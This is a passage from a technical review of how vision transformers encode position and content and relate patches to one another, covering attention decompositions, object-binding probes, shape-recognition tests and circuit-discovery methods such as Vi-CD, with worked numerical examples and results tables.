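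For example, suppose each group has four patches. The signal group contains four copies of $+w$, and six other groups each contain one stray $-w$. Adding up all the patches gives $4 - 6 = -2$, which has the wrong sign. Jelassi and colleagues prove that any model that only computes a weighted sum of the patches and then applies some function to it gets at least one picture in eight wrong. Suppose instead that each patch attends equally to all the patches in its own group, and the network cubes the results before adding them. Each of the four signal patches then contributes $1^3 = 1$. The four patches in each group with a stray feature together contribute $4 \cdot (-1/4)^3 = -1/16$. The total is $4 - 6/16 = 3.625$, which has the right sign.

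The network in the proof does much the same with one attention layer, one head and a polynomial in place of the cube. Jelassi and colleagues fix the query and key matrices to the identity and train the table of scores directly, together with one value vector $v$. With unlimited data, gradient descent goes through three phases:

1. The value vector $v$ grows in the direction of $w$. The network can now detect the feature but still just adds up the patches, so it makes many errors.
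2. The scores between patches of the same group grow faster than those between groups.
3. Attention now favours the right groups, so $v$ grows again and the error falls towards zero.

A second theorem extends the result to a limited number of training pictures and a random starting point. With high probability, the network learns both patch association and the correct labels. It can reuse the groups on a new task with the same layout but a different feature, so retraining only $v$ takes very few examples, while a method that starts without the groups needs many more.

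Jelassi and colleagues prove that another transformer can label almost all the pictures correctly even though, for every position, the $C$ most similar position vectors include none from its own group. So patch association comes from how gradient descent reaches a solution. It also depends on the data. When they filled the patches with independent random noise and used a small convolutional network to assign the labels, a one-layer vision transformer learned to predict the labels, but its position vectors did not reflect the groups.

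The theorem is also limited because its proof fixes the query and key matrices. In the proof, patches with similar position vectors automatically attend to each other, but in an ordinary head, $M$ can make a patch attend to positions with quite different vectors. The theorem therefore explains the grid pattern in position tables better than it explains attention in trained networks.

Two experiments go beyond the artificial data. In the first, Jelassi and colleagues cut the small photographs of CIFAR-100 into blocks and rearranged the blocks in the same way in every picture. The vision transformer was as accurate as before, while two convolutional networks did much worse when the blocks were small. The transformer's position similarities looked disordered at first, but showed the usual local pattern once the researchers undid the rearrangement. This fits with Mannes's finding that networks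 given a new shuffling at every step learned no such pattern.

In the second, a ViT-Tiny with positional attention reached 68.9% on ImageNet, compared with 71.9% for an ordinary one. So a network trained with attention weights that ignore content can classify fairly well. An ordinary network can use all four terms and may rely on them quite differently.

### Splitting the tokens of a trained network

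In later blocks, attention and MLPs have mixed content with position, so there is no separate $x_i$ and $p_i$ to multiply out. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* uses averages to separate the two. It compares a supervised ViT-B/16 with a four-register DINOv2-B/14 on 5,000 ImageNet validation images.

The first step is to split each token into an overall average, a position part and a content part, the same split used earlier to trace how position fades with depth. Suppose each token is one number, and there are two pictures with two patches each. The left and right patches have values of 5 and 1 in the first picture and 7 and 3 in the second. The overall average is 4. The left patches average 6 and the right ones 2, so the position parts are 2 and −2. The content part is what remains, which is −1 for both patches of the first picture and 1 for both patches of the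 second.

These names are only approximate. The position part also includes what photographs usually show at a given place, such as sky at the top. The content part includes everything that varies between pictures, so a token that marks the left edge of a dog counts as content even though it describes a location.

As a check, the researchers trained linear probes to predict position. Probes on the full tokens were nearly perfect in early layers and about 20% accurate in the deepest layers of both models. In layers 5 to 8, they were much more accurate on DINOv2 than on the other model. Probes on the content parts did no better than chance. This was inevitable because the content part averages zero at every position, so a linear classifier has nothing to learn from it. The check does not rule out non-linear traces of position, such as content that varies more in the centre than at the edge.

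The second step applies a singular value decomposition to each head's matrix $M$. This rewrites the matrix as a sum of at most 64 simple pieces, called modes:

$$a_i^\top M a_j = \sum_m \sigma_m\,(a_i \cdot u_m)(a_j \cdot v_m).$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the full tokens, $\sigma_m$ is the strength of mode $m$, and the directions $u_m$ are at right angles to each other, as are the $v_m$. Suppose $u_m$ is a direction for ears, $v_m$ is one for snouts, and $\sigma_m = 3$. If the query token has a component of 2 along $u_m$ and the key token has a component of 1 along $v_m$, the mode adds $3 \times 2 \times 1 = 6$ to the score before the division by 8. If the two tokens swap roles, the mode may add nothing.

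The third step combines the two splits. Each token has an average part, a position part and a content part, so each mode has nine pairings of a query part with a key part. The *energy* of a pairing is its squared contribution, summed over tokens. The paper averages the two directions of each mixed pairing, such as content–position and position–content, which reduces the nine pairings to six categories.

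### Energy, averages and what attention ignores

In both models, content–content and content–position pairings together hold most of the energy, especially in the deeper layers. DINOv2 puts more of its energy into content–position pairings than the supervised model does in every layer. (The paper shows the shares only as curves.)

Shi and colleagues treat the mixed terms as small on average. Their claim and these results can both be true, because a term that is 2 for half of the pictures and −2 for the other half averages 0 but has a mean square of 4. Mixed terms behave like this whenever their sign depends on what a patch shows. The energy is the better guide to a single picture, because the network computes attention separately for each one.

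A varying term that averages zero can still make patches attract more attention on average than patches without it, because the softmax uses exponentials. A score of 0 gives an exponential of 1, but scores of 2 and −2 give 7.39 and 0.14, which average 3.76.

Energy has its own weaknesses as a measure of attention. Two modes that add 3 and −3 to the same score cancel out, yet both have energy. Energy also includes contributions that are equal for all keys, which don't affect how a head divides attention among the patches. In the two-picture example, both patches of a picture have the same content part, so any given query gives them the same content score. If that score were 6, its energy would be 36, but it wouldn't favour either patch.

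Real tokens also share content about the whole picture. The position parts have no common component because they average to zero over the grid, so the measurement may overstate how much content guides attention between patches. Subtracting each picture's average key before measuring energy would remove this bias.

### Heads and modes that specialize

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* plots all 9,216 modes of each network in a triangle to see whether single modes mix the pairings. The triangle's corners represent content, position and the overall average. Most modes lie near a corner, and this pattern is slightly clearer in DINOv2.

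Some of DINOv2's content–content modes connect the parts of an animal, such as an ear with a snout. Its position–position modes form wave-like patterns or gradients that run from left to right or top to bottom. Its content–position modes respond to particular object parts depending on their position.

The paper reports that whole heads specialize in the same way, and concludes that studying a network head by head makes sense. But its appendix describes the specialization as stronger in modes than in heads, because modes within one head often do different things. A "content head" may therefore contain several position modes. The researchers didn't remove any modes or heads, so the triangles show how the pairings are distributed but not what each one contributes to the label.

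The energy is also spread over more modes in DINOv2 than in the supervised model, where a few strong modes dominate the scores. Stable rank measures this spread. It is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the square of the largest one. Singular values of 4, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 18/16, or about 1.1, while three values of 2 give 3. DINOv2 has a considerably higher stable rank than the supervised model in every layer.

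*Parabolic Positional Encoding* (2026) measures specialization more directly, because its encoding makes each attention weight a product of a position factor and a content factor. In a model trained on ImageNet, only a few heads were clearly specialized. Head 2 of layer 2 depended mainly on position, and head 10 of layer 1 mainly on content. The specialized heads were concentrated in the first five layers. This pattern is less clear-cut than a division into three classes of head throughout the network, though the two results come from different encodings and measures.

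Heads can also specialize by the kind of content they attend to. *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared a model in which all patches attend to each other with one that restricts attention to windows. With full attention, some heads concentrated on foreground objects and others on the background. In the windowed model, the heads' attention maps looked alike and showed the window borders. A content–content term could produce the split between foreground and background, but attention maps alone can't show which term is responsible.

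### What happens to position and content with depth

By layer 5, the supervised model's position parts nearly collapse onto a line, while DINOv2's do not. The supervised model may still encode both coordinates, because *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* plots only the three directions with the most variation, and a probe can use all 768.

The researchers correlated each layer's tokens with those of every other layer to compare how the tokens change. DINOv2's full tokens stayed fairly similar from early to late layers, but their content parts changed much more, so much of the similarity came from a position part that persisted across layers. In the supervised model, the content parts stayed about as similar as the full tokens. The paper suggests that the supervised model mostly refines each patch, while DINOv2 adds information from other parts of the object. The correlations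 are consistent with this, but they measure only how much the content changes, not where the new information comes from.

It attributes these differences to self-supervision, but the two models also differ in training data, patch size (16 or 14 pixels, so 196 or 256 patches) and registers. Registers could matter a great deal because they let the model store global information outside the patches. Comparing models that differ only in training objective would show whether self-supervision is the cause.

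### Low energy and the effect on the label

Position matters even though position–position pairings account for a small share of the energy. It also enters the mixed pairings, and attention copies it through the values, which the energy measure ignores. In the models that Mannes and colleagues tested, giving patches the wrong position features lowered accuracy by 24 to 31 points. A term with little energy can also have a steady effect. If a term adds 1 to the score of a patch's neighbour in every picture, it always multiplies the neighbour's weight relative to other patches by 2.7, but it has only a quarter of the energy of a term that switches between 2 and −2.

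The best test of a term is to delete it and measure how much worse the network performs. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models* (Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa, 2026) does this in a network small enough for the four-term expansion to hold throughout. The network has one attention layer with four heads, and no MLPs or layer normalization. Each image is a row of ten pixels containing one or two objects, each a single pixel. The network learned to match these images with captions such as "17 is on the left of 19", where the numbers stand for kinds of object. The researchers tested it on pairs of objects that had never appeared together in training.

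One head consistently gave most of the class token's attention to the object on the right, and the other three favoured the one on the left. In the expansion for the head that favoured the right, multiplying the class token's embedding by the position vectors gave a score that rose steadily from left to right. The content–content term favoured object 19 over object 17, but the rise in the position score outweighed this preference, so the object on the right got more attention whichever order the two were in.

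Deleting this term in all four heads reduced accuracy at telling left from right to nearly 50%, the level of guessing. The network still recognized which two objects were present. Deleting the other position terms did less damage. Removing position from the values also lowered accuracy to 50%, so the network needed position both in the attention scores and in the information it copied.

Yamamoto and colleagues classify the decisive term as an interaction between token content and position, but the class token's embedding is the same for every picture. The term is therefore a fixed preference for one side, and the factor decomposition would not count it as content. The experiment shows that a mixed term can determine an answer, but not that the content–position energy between DINOv2's patches has a similar role. The researchers found the same slope in pictures of four by four pixels, where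 the network matched 98% of new pairs correctly, but leave open whether large models trained on photographs use it.

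## How patches are related to each other: neighbours, objects and shape

A single attention score relates one patch to another. Recognizing an object from its parts, or deciding whether two objects match, takes many such scores across several layers.

### Heads that look at neighbours

Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far each head of a trained vision transformer looks. If $r_i$ is the place of patch $i$ in the picture, its attention distance is

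$$d_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\|r_i - r_j\|.$$

If a patch attends equally to itself and the patch directly above it, the head's mean attention distance for that patch is half a patch, or 8 pixels in a ViT-B/16. For a head that attends equally to the whole 14-by-14 grid, the mean over all patches is about seven patches.

In the lowest layers, some heads attended to most of the picture, while others consistently attended to patches near the query patch. Average attention distance grew with depth. Local attention was less pronounced in hybrid models, where a convolutional network processes the picture first, so local heads may do a similar job to early convolutional layers. The average doesn't show a head's exact pattern. A head that always attends to the patch two places to the left has an average distance of 2, and so does one that splits its attention evenly between the query patch itself and another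 four places away.

One hypothesis is that these local heads form part of a circuit similar to the induction circuits of language models. In an induction circuit, one head copies information about the preceding word into each token. A later head uses this to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it then will come next. In the proposed visual version, an early head records which patches surround a given patch, and a later "composition head" moves their features into that patch's token. The model could then combine a green diagonal line and a small curve into a representation of a grasshopper's head.

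Attention maps of a supervised ViT-B/32 show early heads that concentrate on the surrounding patches, and more global patterns from about layer 8 or 9. The composition head is conjecture and may be unnecessary, because an attention head already copies the values of the patches it attends to. A neighbour head could therefore bring the features together in one step and leave the MLP to combine them. But if such a head gives equal weight to the left and right neighbours, swapping their values leaves its output unchanged. To preserve the arrangement, the network would need separate heads for different directions, or position information in the values.

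Activation patching could decide the matter. Take a picture of a grasshopper and a copy in which one patch next to the insect's head shows only background. Then choose a later MLP neuron that is active on the central patch in the first picture but not in the second:

1. Run the altered picture with the neighbour head's output from the original. If the neuron becomes active again, this head carries the missing information.
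2. Repeat this, but hold the suspected composition head's output at its value for the altered picture. The hypothesis predicts that the neuron now stays inactive. If it becomes active anyway, the information has taken another route.
3. Give the neighbour head's original output only to the composition head. The neuron should become active again.

Other heads with the same attention distance would serve as controls. Swapping the contents of two neighbouring patches would show whether the circuit depends on their arrangement or only on their presence.

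### Judging whether two objects are the same

To study how vision transformers compare objects, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, fine-tuned them on two tasks, using objects drawn from 16 simple shapes and 16 colours. In the discrimination task, the model classifies two objects as "same" if they match in both shape and colour. The relational match-to-sample task requires comparing the results of two comparisons, because the model classifies two pairs as "same" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. Two red squares and two blue circles therefore count as "same", although no object in one pair resembles any in the other.

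Each object filled exactly one or four patches, so the researchers knew which tokens belonged to it. CLIP and DINOv2 models reached at least 97% accuracy on new pictures in both tasks.

To see how information moved, Lepori and colleagues measured how much of each head's attention stayed within an object. In a 12-layer CLIP model, attention within objects dominated the first six layers and was strongest at layer 3. They call this phase perceptual and the phase of attention between objects relational. In the discrimination task, attention between the two objects of a pair peaked at layer 6. In the match-to-sample task, it peaked at layer 5, and attention between the pairs peaked afterwards. After layer 6, the object patches attended almost entirely to the background, possibly because a few background patches served as registers.

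They intervened on the object tokens to test what these contribute. They searched the tokens for separate sets of directions that encode colour and shape. If a picture shows a red square and a blue square, replacing the colour part of the blue square's tokens with that of a red object from another picture should change the answer to "same". This worked for both colour and shape in the early layers. From layer 5 on, the success rate was at chance or below, so the later layers evidently no longer take shape and colour from these tokens.

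Lepori and colleagues then inserted the same artificial colour or shape vector into both objects. The model's judgements followed the change best when this vector was the sum of two real ones, less well when it was a blend of two, and not at all when it was random. The comparison therefore doesn't rely on a memorized list of objects, but it works only for vectors fairly close to familiar ones.

In the match-to-sample task, a linear probe could detect from layer 5 onwards whether a pair matched. The probe also provides one direction for "same" and one for "different". At layer 5, adding the "different" direction to the tokens of a matching pair reliably changed the model's judgement of that pair. In deeper layers it no longer did, although the probe remained just as accurate. Adding the direction that agreed with the model's existing judgement had little effect. As in Huang and Chang's counting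 study, the information could still be read from tokens that no longer controlled the answer.

Not every model learned to work in two phases. A DINO model fine-tuned on the match-to-sample task showed no such sequence, and a network trained from scratch on the discrimination task had almost no heads that stayed within objects. Lepori and colleagues tried to repair the from-scratch networks with two extra training losses. The first made shape and colour readable from separate halves of the object tokens' dimensions. The second rewarded attention within objects in early layers and between objects in later ones:

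| Task | Extra loss | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | New shape–colour combinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination | none | 77.3% | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Discrimination | separate shape and colour | 97.3% | 94.6% | 86.1% |
| Discrimination | attention in phases | 95.6% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Match-to-sample | none | 49.2% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Match-to-sample | separate shape and colour | 53.9% | 54.4% | 54.1% |
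| Match-to-sample | attention in phases | 66.1% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Match-to-sample | both | 95.1% | 94.1% | 77.4% |

Either loss was enough for the simpler task, but the harder one required both. With only the attention loss, the network memorized some of the training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones. These results show that a network can learn the tasks when training pushes it towards the two phases, but they don't prove that CLIP succeeds for the same reason. Lepori and colleagues suspect that the amount of pre-training data matters more than the training objective. They haven't identified the individual heads and MLPs that make the comparison.

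### Which patches belong to one object

In photographs, objects don't line up with the patch grid, so a network has to work out which patches belong together. Cognitive scientists call this *object binding*. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to predict whether two patch tokens $x$ and $y$ belong to the same object. Their best probe computes

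$$\sigma\!\left(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b\right),$$

where $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. Like an attention head, the probe projects both tokens into a smaller space and takes a dot product.

A probe that only adds two patches' tokens would have difficulty telling whether the patches belong to the same object. Suppose the tokens for one object's patches contain the number 1 and those for another's contain −1. The sum is 2 or −2 for two patches of the same object and 0 for patches of different objects, so no single threshold on the sum separates the two cases. The product does separate them, because it is 1 for the same object and −1 for different ones.

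Li and colleagues tested this on photographs from ADE20K. Always answering "different" would be right for 72.6% of the patch pairs, so the accuracies have to be read against that figure:

| Model | Depth of best layer (0 to 1) | Accuracy at that layer | Points above 72.6% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 Large | 0.78 | 90.2% | 17.6 |
| DINOv2 giant | 0.77 | 88.8% | 16.2 |
| DINOv2 Base | 0.82 | 87.5% | 14.9 |
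| DINOv2 Small | 1.00 | 86.7% | 14.1 |
| Supervised ViT-L | 0.39 | 84.2% | 11.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 0.65 | 82.9% | 10.3 |
| MAE ViT-L | 0.13 | 76.3% | 3.7 |

MAE learns by reconstructing the pixels of hidden patches. Its low score shows that the architecture alone doesn't produce a strong binding signal. In DINOv2 Large, the probe also did better than one that assigned each patch to an object class and then compared the classes, so the tokens contain more information than object class.

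In a test picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat, the probe increasingly separated the individual objects in the middle layers of DINOv2 Large, then grouped all the red cars together in later layers. Separating the identical cars depends on position. In a network without position signals, two patches with the same pixels have the same token in every layer, because they have the same query and attend to the same set of keys. Li and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 uses position to tell similar objects apart and then discards the position information.

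To test whether the network uses the binding signal, they took the part of each layer 18 token that lies along the probe's directions and shuffled these parts among the patches. In a second test, they replaced each patch's part with the average over its object, using hand-drawn outlines. They retrained the segmentation layers each time. Besides ordinary (semantic) segmentation, they measured instance segmentation, which also separates objects of the same class:

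| Change at layer 18 | Semantic segmentation (mIoU) | Instance segmentation (mIoU) | DINO training loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44.1 | 35.1 | 0.618 |
| Half shuffled | 41.0 | 31.4 | 0.659 |
| All shuffled | 39.2 | 28.2 | 0.675 |
| Mixed equally with the object's average | 44.9 | 36.4 | – |
| Replaced by the object's average | 43.6 | 37.0 | – |

Shuffling reduced instance segmentation performance the most, which is expected if these directions distinguish objects. But the directions probably also encode class or texture, and losing that information would harm segmentation too. An equally large shuffle along other directions would show how much of the loss is specific to binding. The gain in the last row is less informative, because the hand-drawn outlines supply part of the answer. Li and colleagues also found that attention correlates with the probe's scores in the middle layers,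 and they conclude that the network uses the signal to direct attention. The two reported correlations, 0.16 and 0.20, are too weak to establish that. They acknowledge that they haven't shown a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

The average accuracy also hides a strong effect of distance. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, trained similar probes on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs. For patches of the same object at a distance of $d$ patches, the probability of the answer "same" roughly followed

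$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c.$$

In DINOv3 Large, for objects of 32 to 64 patches, it fell from 0.74 for patches less than three apart to 0.54 for those more than 22 apart. Objects of other sizes gave similar curves. Large objects contain more distant pairs, so accuracy on same-object pairs fell from 97.5% for objects of two to four patches to 61.6% for those of 64 or more.

Singal interprets the constant $c$ as a signal of class that doesn't depend on distance. The curve alone can't show this, because it includes only pairs from the same object and gives no comparison with the probability for different objects at the same distance. Better support comes from the finding that the probes were 12 to 13 points less accurate at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, even when the pairs were matched for distance or object size. For a classifier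 based on cosine similarity, the gap was only about 5 to 6 points.

The cause of the decline with distance is unknown. Patches of one object usually lie close together, so a probe could learn to use the position information in the tokens as evidence that two nearby patches belong to the same object. Singal lists position encoding among the possible explanations and proposes disturbing it as the next test. One way to do this would be to exchange position features between patches, as Mannes and colleagues did.

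### Recognizing shape from the arrangement of parts

Recognizing an object's shape requires knowing how its parts are arranged, as well as which patches belong to it. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, using pairs of pictures made of the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces show a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

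A diffusion model, which creates pictures by removing noise step by step, produced these anagrams. At each step, it predicted the noise once for each arrangement of the pieces. The method then moved the second prediction back into the original order and combined it with the first, so the resulting pieces had to suit both animals.

The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which a model recognizes *both* pictures. With nine categories, guessing succeeds for one pair in 81, or about 1.2%. A model that answers "wolf" for both pictures in the wolf–elephant pair gets one right but gets no credit for the pair. A vision transformer without position signals must score zero if the pieces line up with its patches, because it produces the same logits for both arrangements.

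Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models, including these:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Configural Shape Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| BagNet-33 | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| BagNet-9 | 41.4% | 2.8% |

SigLIP and the supervised model have almost the same ImageNet accuracy but very different shape scores, so a network can classify photographs well with little sensitivity to overall shape. The scores are multiples of 1/72, which suggests a test of only 72 pairs. A test that small can separate these two models but can't rank models with similar scores.

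The BagNets serve as a control because they are convolutional networks whose features cover at most 33 or 9 pixels, so they can't relate distant parts. Their low scores suggest that the joins between neighbouring pieces aren't enough to solve the task. Training methods that make a network classify by shape rather than texture when the two conflict also hardly raised the score. Such training can work by making the network use texture less, without making it better at recognizing shape.

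To test how DINOv2 relates distant parts, Doshi and colleagues restricted the attention of its patches within selected blocks. When patches could attend only to others within one or two steps, the class token changed greatly and the shape score dropped, most of all in the middle blocks. Limiting attention to patches beyond that distance changed little. The supervised ViT-B/16 depended less on long-range attention.

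Doshi and colleagues conclude that long-range attention is both necessary and sufficient, but their two restrictions differ greatly in size. At most 13 of DINOv2's 256 patches lie within two steps of any given patch, counting along rows and columns and including the patch itself. The first restriction therefore excludes at least 243 distant patches, while the second excludes at most 13 nearby ones. The experiment shows that the middle blocks need distant patches, but a fairer test of whether they need nearby ones would exclude equal numbers of each.

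Position also seems to matter for recognizing shape. *Local to Contextually-Local Representations* (2025) separates patch tokens into content and position. In models that recognize shape well, image content stays tied to its place through many layers, and the position part becomes more refined over those same layers rather than in a separate late stage. Meanwhile, the attention heads gradually shift from short-range to long-range interactions. Models that recognize shape poorly lose the location of content early and don't refine the position part. Registers help stabilize the position part by keeping global information out of the patches, and they also improve shape recognition.

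*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* likewise attributes DINOv2's ability to recognize shape to middle layers that keep the two-dimensional grid while they enrich the content. But it compares only two models, which differ in many other ways. The supervised SAM network of Mannes and colleagues keeps exact positions almost to the end, so if it did badly on the anagrams, that would show that keeping position is not enough to recognize shape. Scrambling the position features in DINOv2's middle layers would test whether keeping position is necessary.

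### What language models do with the patch tokens

Many vision-language models pass the patch tokens of an image encoder to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. These models often name objects correctly but confuse left and right. In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied why this happens in LLaVA 1.5, an open model from 2023 that uses a CLIP encoder. Newer models may behave differently. The encoder's 576 tokens form a 24-by-24 grid, but the language model receives them as a single sequence, so a patch and the one directly below it are 24 steps apart.

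Qi and colleagues shuffled these tokens before they entered the language model:

| Benchmark | Original order | Shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VQAv2 | 78.2% | 77.4% |
| POPE | 87.3% | 87.1% |
| GQA | 61.4% | 58.6% |
| CV-Bench 2D | 56.6% | 56.3% |

They conclude that the language model treats the picture largely as an unordered bag of tokens. The model could still use layout, because the shuffle takes place after the encoder and each token keeps whatever position information the encoder left in it. The permutation test by Mannes instead moves the patch contents before the encoder processes them.

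A second experiment suggests that the benchmarks themselves require little spatial information. Qi and colleagues retrained the model with fewer tokens, made by averaging the original ones. Even with one token for the whole picture, accuracy fell by at most 8.5% on the three benchmarks they tested.

They therefore built a stricter test of 500 pictures with two to six coloured shapes and 3,000 questions, such as whether the circle is below the square. LLaVA 1.5 answered 56.6% correctly. It did much better on questions about a place in the picture (71–80%) than on questions about the relation between two objects (34–39%).

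Qi and colleagues blame the length of the image tokens, which ranges from 10 to 1,000, compared with about 1 or less for text tokens. They argue that such long vectors drown out the rotary position signal in attention. This does not fully explain the problem, because normalization removes a token's length before attention, as it does for attention sinks. Long tokens could still cause trouble because each layer adds its output to the token, and the same addition changes a long vector's direction less than a short one's.

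Whatever the mechanism, retraining with image tokens scaled to the length of text tokens raised the score on the new test from 56.6% to 59.3%. Adding features from the encoder's middle layers raised it to 64.8%, and raised scores on questions about relations to 41–51%. These features probably supply local detail that CLIP's final layers have lost, but they also give the language model other kinds of information.

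Alam, Murali and colleagues (*The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models*, 2026) found that encoders with two-dimensional position encodings and training objectives other than CLIP's can improve spatial reasoning on several benchmarks. They argue that CLIP-style training often discards the picture's structure by flattening the picture into a sequence. However, flattening alone loses nothing as long as each patch token still encodes its row and column.

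## Circuits for a whole class decision

Several groups have extracted circuits for the class decision as a whole, although researchers have not yet identified which heads compare two objects or group the patches of a single object. A circuit is meant to show which components produce class information, whereas applying the classifier to single tokens shows where that information appears.

### Why pictures make large circuits

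Circuit studies of language models mostly use short sentences, so they can treat each head as a separate node at every word. A ViT-B/16 processes 197 tokens per image, so a graph built this way would be far too large to read. Żukowska and colleagues therefore use one node per head or MLP for the whole image. They also give each attention layer a single shared input, so an earlier component connects to the layer rather than to each of its twelve heads. The resulting graph for a ViT-B has about 2,000 edges, compared with about 11,600 if every head had its own input. If the graph had a separate copy of each node for every token, it would have about 400,000 edges, plus the 5.6 million attention weights that link tokens to each other.

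Pictures also have no equivalent of swapping one word for another, so Żukowska and colleagues paint plausible background over the object. If they covered it with a grey rectangle, the network might react to the unfamiliar rectangle rather than to the missing object.

### Cutting edges one at a time

Their method, Vi-CD (Visual Circuit Discovery), adapts a procedure from language models:

1. Take 128 pictures of one class that the network classifies correctly, each with a copy in which background replaces the object.
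2. Run the network on both versions and record what every head and MLP adds to the residual stream.
3. Choose an edge and give the receiving component the sender's output from the copy instead of the original.
4. If the logit of the target class barely changes, leave the edge cut. Otherwise restore it.
5. Go on to the next edge, with all earlier cuts still in place.

Let $r_u(x)$ be what component $u$ adds for the original picture and $r_u(\tilde x)$ what it adds for the copy. Component $v$ then receives

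$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_u \left( i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde x) \right),$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if it has been cut. A cut edge still carries a signal, namely the one it would carry if the object were missing.

On a supervised ViT-B, Vi-CD's circuits reached almost perfect accuracy on their target class with fewer than 10% of the edges. The strongest competing method, EAP-IG, needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy. Vi-CD had a similar advantage on OpenCLIP. EAP-IG estimates each edge's effect from gradients instead of testing the edges individually, so it is much faster but less exact.

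### What target-class accuracy can hide

Vi-CD could produce a circuit biased toward its target class, because it uses only the target logit and only pictures of that class. A circuit that output "zebra" for every picture would score 100% on pictures of zebras. Suppose a network gives a picture of a Cardigan corgi a logit of 11 for "Cardigan" and 9 for the similar breed "Pembroke", and that one edge contributes 3 of the 11. That edge may do nothing on pictures of Pembrokes, so a search for the Pembroke circuit would cut it. The resulting circuit would give the Cardigan picture 8 for "Cardigan" and 9 for "Pembroke", so it would misclassify the picture as a Pembroke.

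The closest check on how circuits handle other classes comes from Żukowska and colleagues, who took ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, such as church, parachute and golf ball, and merged the circuits of two classes at a time. They report that the merged circuits could classify pictures of both classes without further training. This would probably have failed if each circuit favoured its own class regardless of the picture. But the merged circuit contains the edges of both, so the test doesn't show how the church circuit alone responds to a parachute. It is also weak evidence about classes as similar as two breeds of corgi. Running each circuit on pictures of all the other classes, and counting how often it gives its own class, would settle the question.

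The 10% figure also needs some care because the other 90% of edges still carry activations from the painted-over copy, which has the same background as the original. An edge that carries only background information has almost the same value in both versions, so the method can cut it with little effect, even though the network still uses that information. Żukowska and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it keeps the circuit focused on the object. But it also means that the circuit is sufficient only when the other edges supply the background.

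Finally, the circuit doesn't show where in the picture the evidence came from. An edge from a head in block 3 to the MLP in block 7, for example, covers all tokens at once. It could carry information about a zebra's stripes within the animal's patches, or a summary already gathered in the class token.

### Several circuits for one class

Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search 20 times per class, each time with a different sample of 128 pictures. They compared the circuits by Jaccard similarity, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Circuits for the same class had a similarity between 0.6 and 0.8. If both circuits have 200 edges, a similarity of 0.6 means that they share 150 of them. Two random sets of 200 edges out of 2,000 would share about 20, a similarity of about 0.05.

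About a third of the edges (34.5%) appeared in at least 90% of the runs for a class. Edges that start from attention heads were the least stable. Circuits for similar classes overlapped more than those for unrelated ones. For example, the Pembroke corgi circuit shared more edges with the Cardigan corgi circuit than with the revolver circuit. The revolver circuit was most like the circuits for rifles.

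Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences between runs to redundancy. Suppose edges A and B carry the same evidence, and the target logit falls by 0.01 if either is removed but by 3 if both are. A search that tests A first will cut A and keep B, while a search that tests B first will do the opposite. Both circuits are faithful, but neither shows that the network has another edge carrying the same evidence.

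Some of the variation between circuits probably comes from small samples rather than redundancy, because the circuits became more alike as the number of pictures per search rose from 8 to 128. Repeating the search on the same pictures with the edges in a different order would separate the two causes. Until then, an edge that appears in nearly every run is better evidence about the network than one that appears in a single circuit.

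### Features in place of the residual stream

Vi-CD identifies components but doesn't show what they contribute. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) instead builds circuits from features whose meaning people can describe. It trains sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2. People annotated 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in all. In a blind comparison, raters found these features easier to interpret than single neurons at every depth, and sixteen people from outside the field reached the same conclusion.

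The features change with depth much as they do in convolutional networks. Early-layer features respond to colours, lines and small patterns within a patch. One detects L-shaped corners, but only if the whole corner lies inside a single patch. By layer 5 (counting from zero), another feature responds to the foreheads of various animals, and later layers contain many features for whole objects. Raters had the most difficulty with the middle layers, where some features seemed to represent things like the gap between two objects.

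To turn the features into a circuit, the method describes each layer by its feature strengths plus an error term for whatever the autoencoder misses. It averages each strength over all tokens and estimates the importance of a connection from feature $u$ to feature $d$ in the next layer as

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u').$$

Here $m$ is the logit of the target class minus the average of all logits, and $u'$ is the median strength of $u$ over the dataset. Suppose $u$ has a strength of 5 instead of its median of 1, each extra unit of $u$ adds 0.5 to $d$, and each extra unit of $d$ adds 0.3 to $m$. The connection then has an importance of $0.3 \times 0.5 \times 4 = 0.6$.

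The search starts at the last layer and selects the $k$ features with the most influence on $m$. It then works back to the first layer, selecting in each layer the $k$ features with the strongest connections to those already chosen. Averaging over tokens makes the search about 200 times faster, so finding a circuit takes a few seconds per picture.

### Three scores for a circuit

The paper defines faithfulness differently from Żukowska and colleagues. It compares the circuit $C$ with the whole model $G$ and with an empty circuit:

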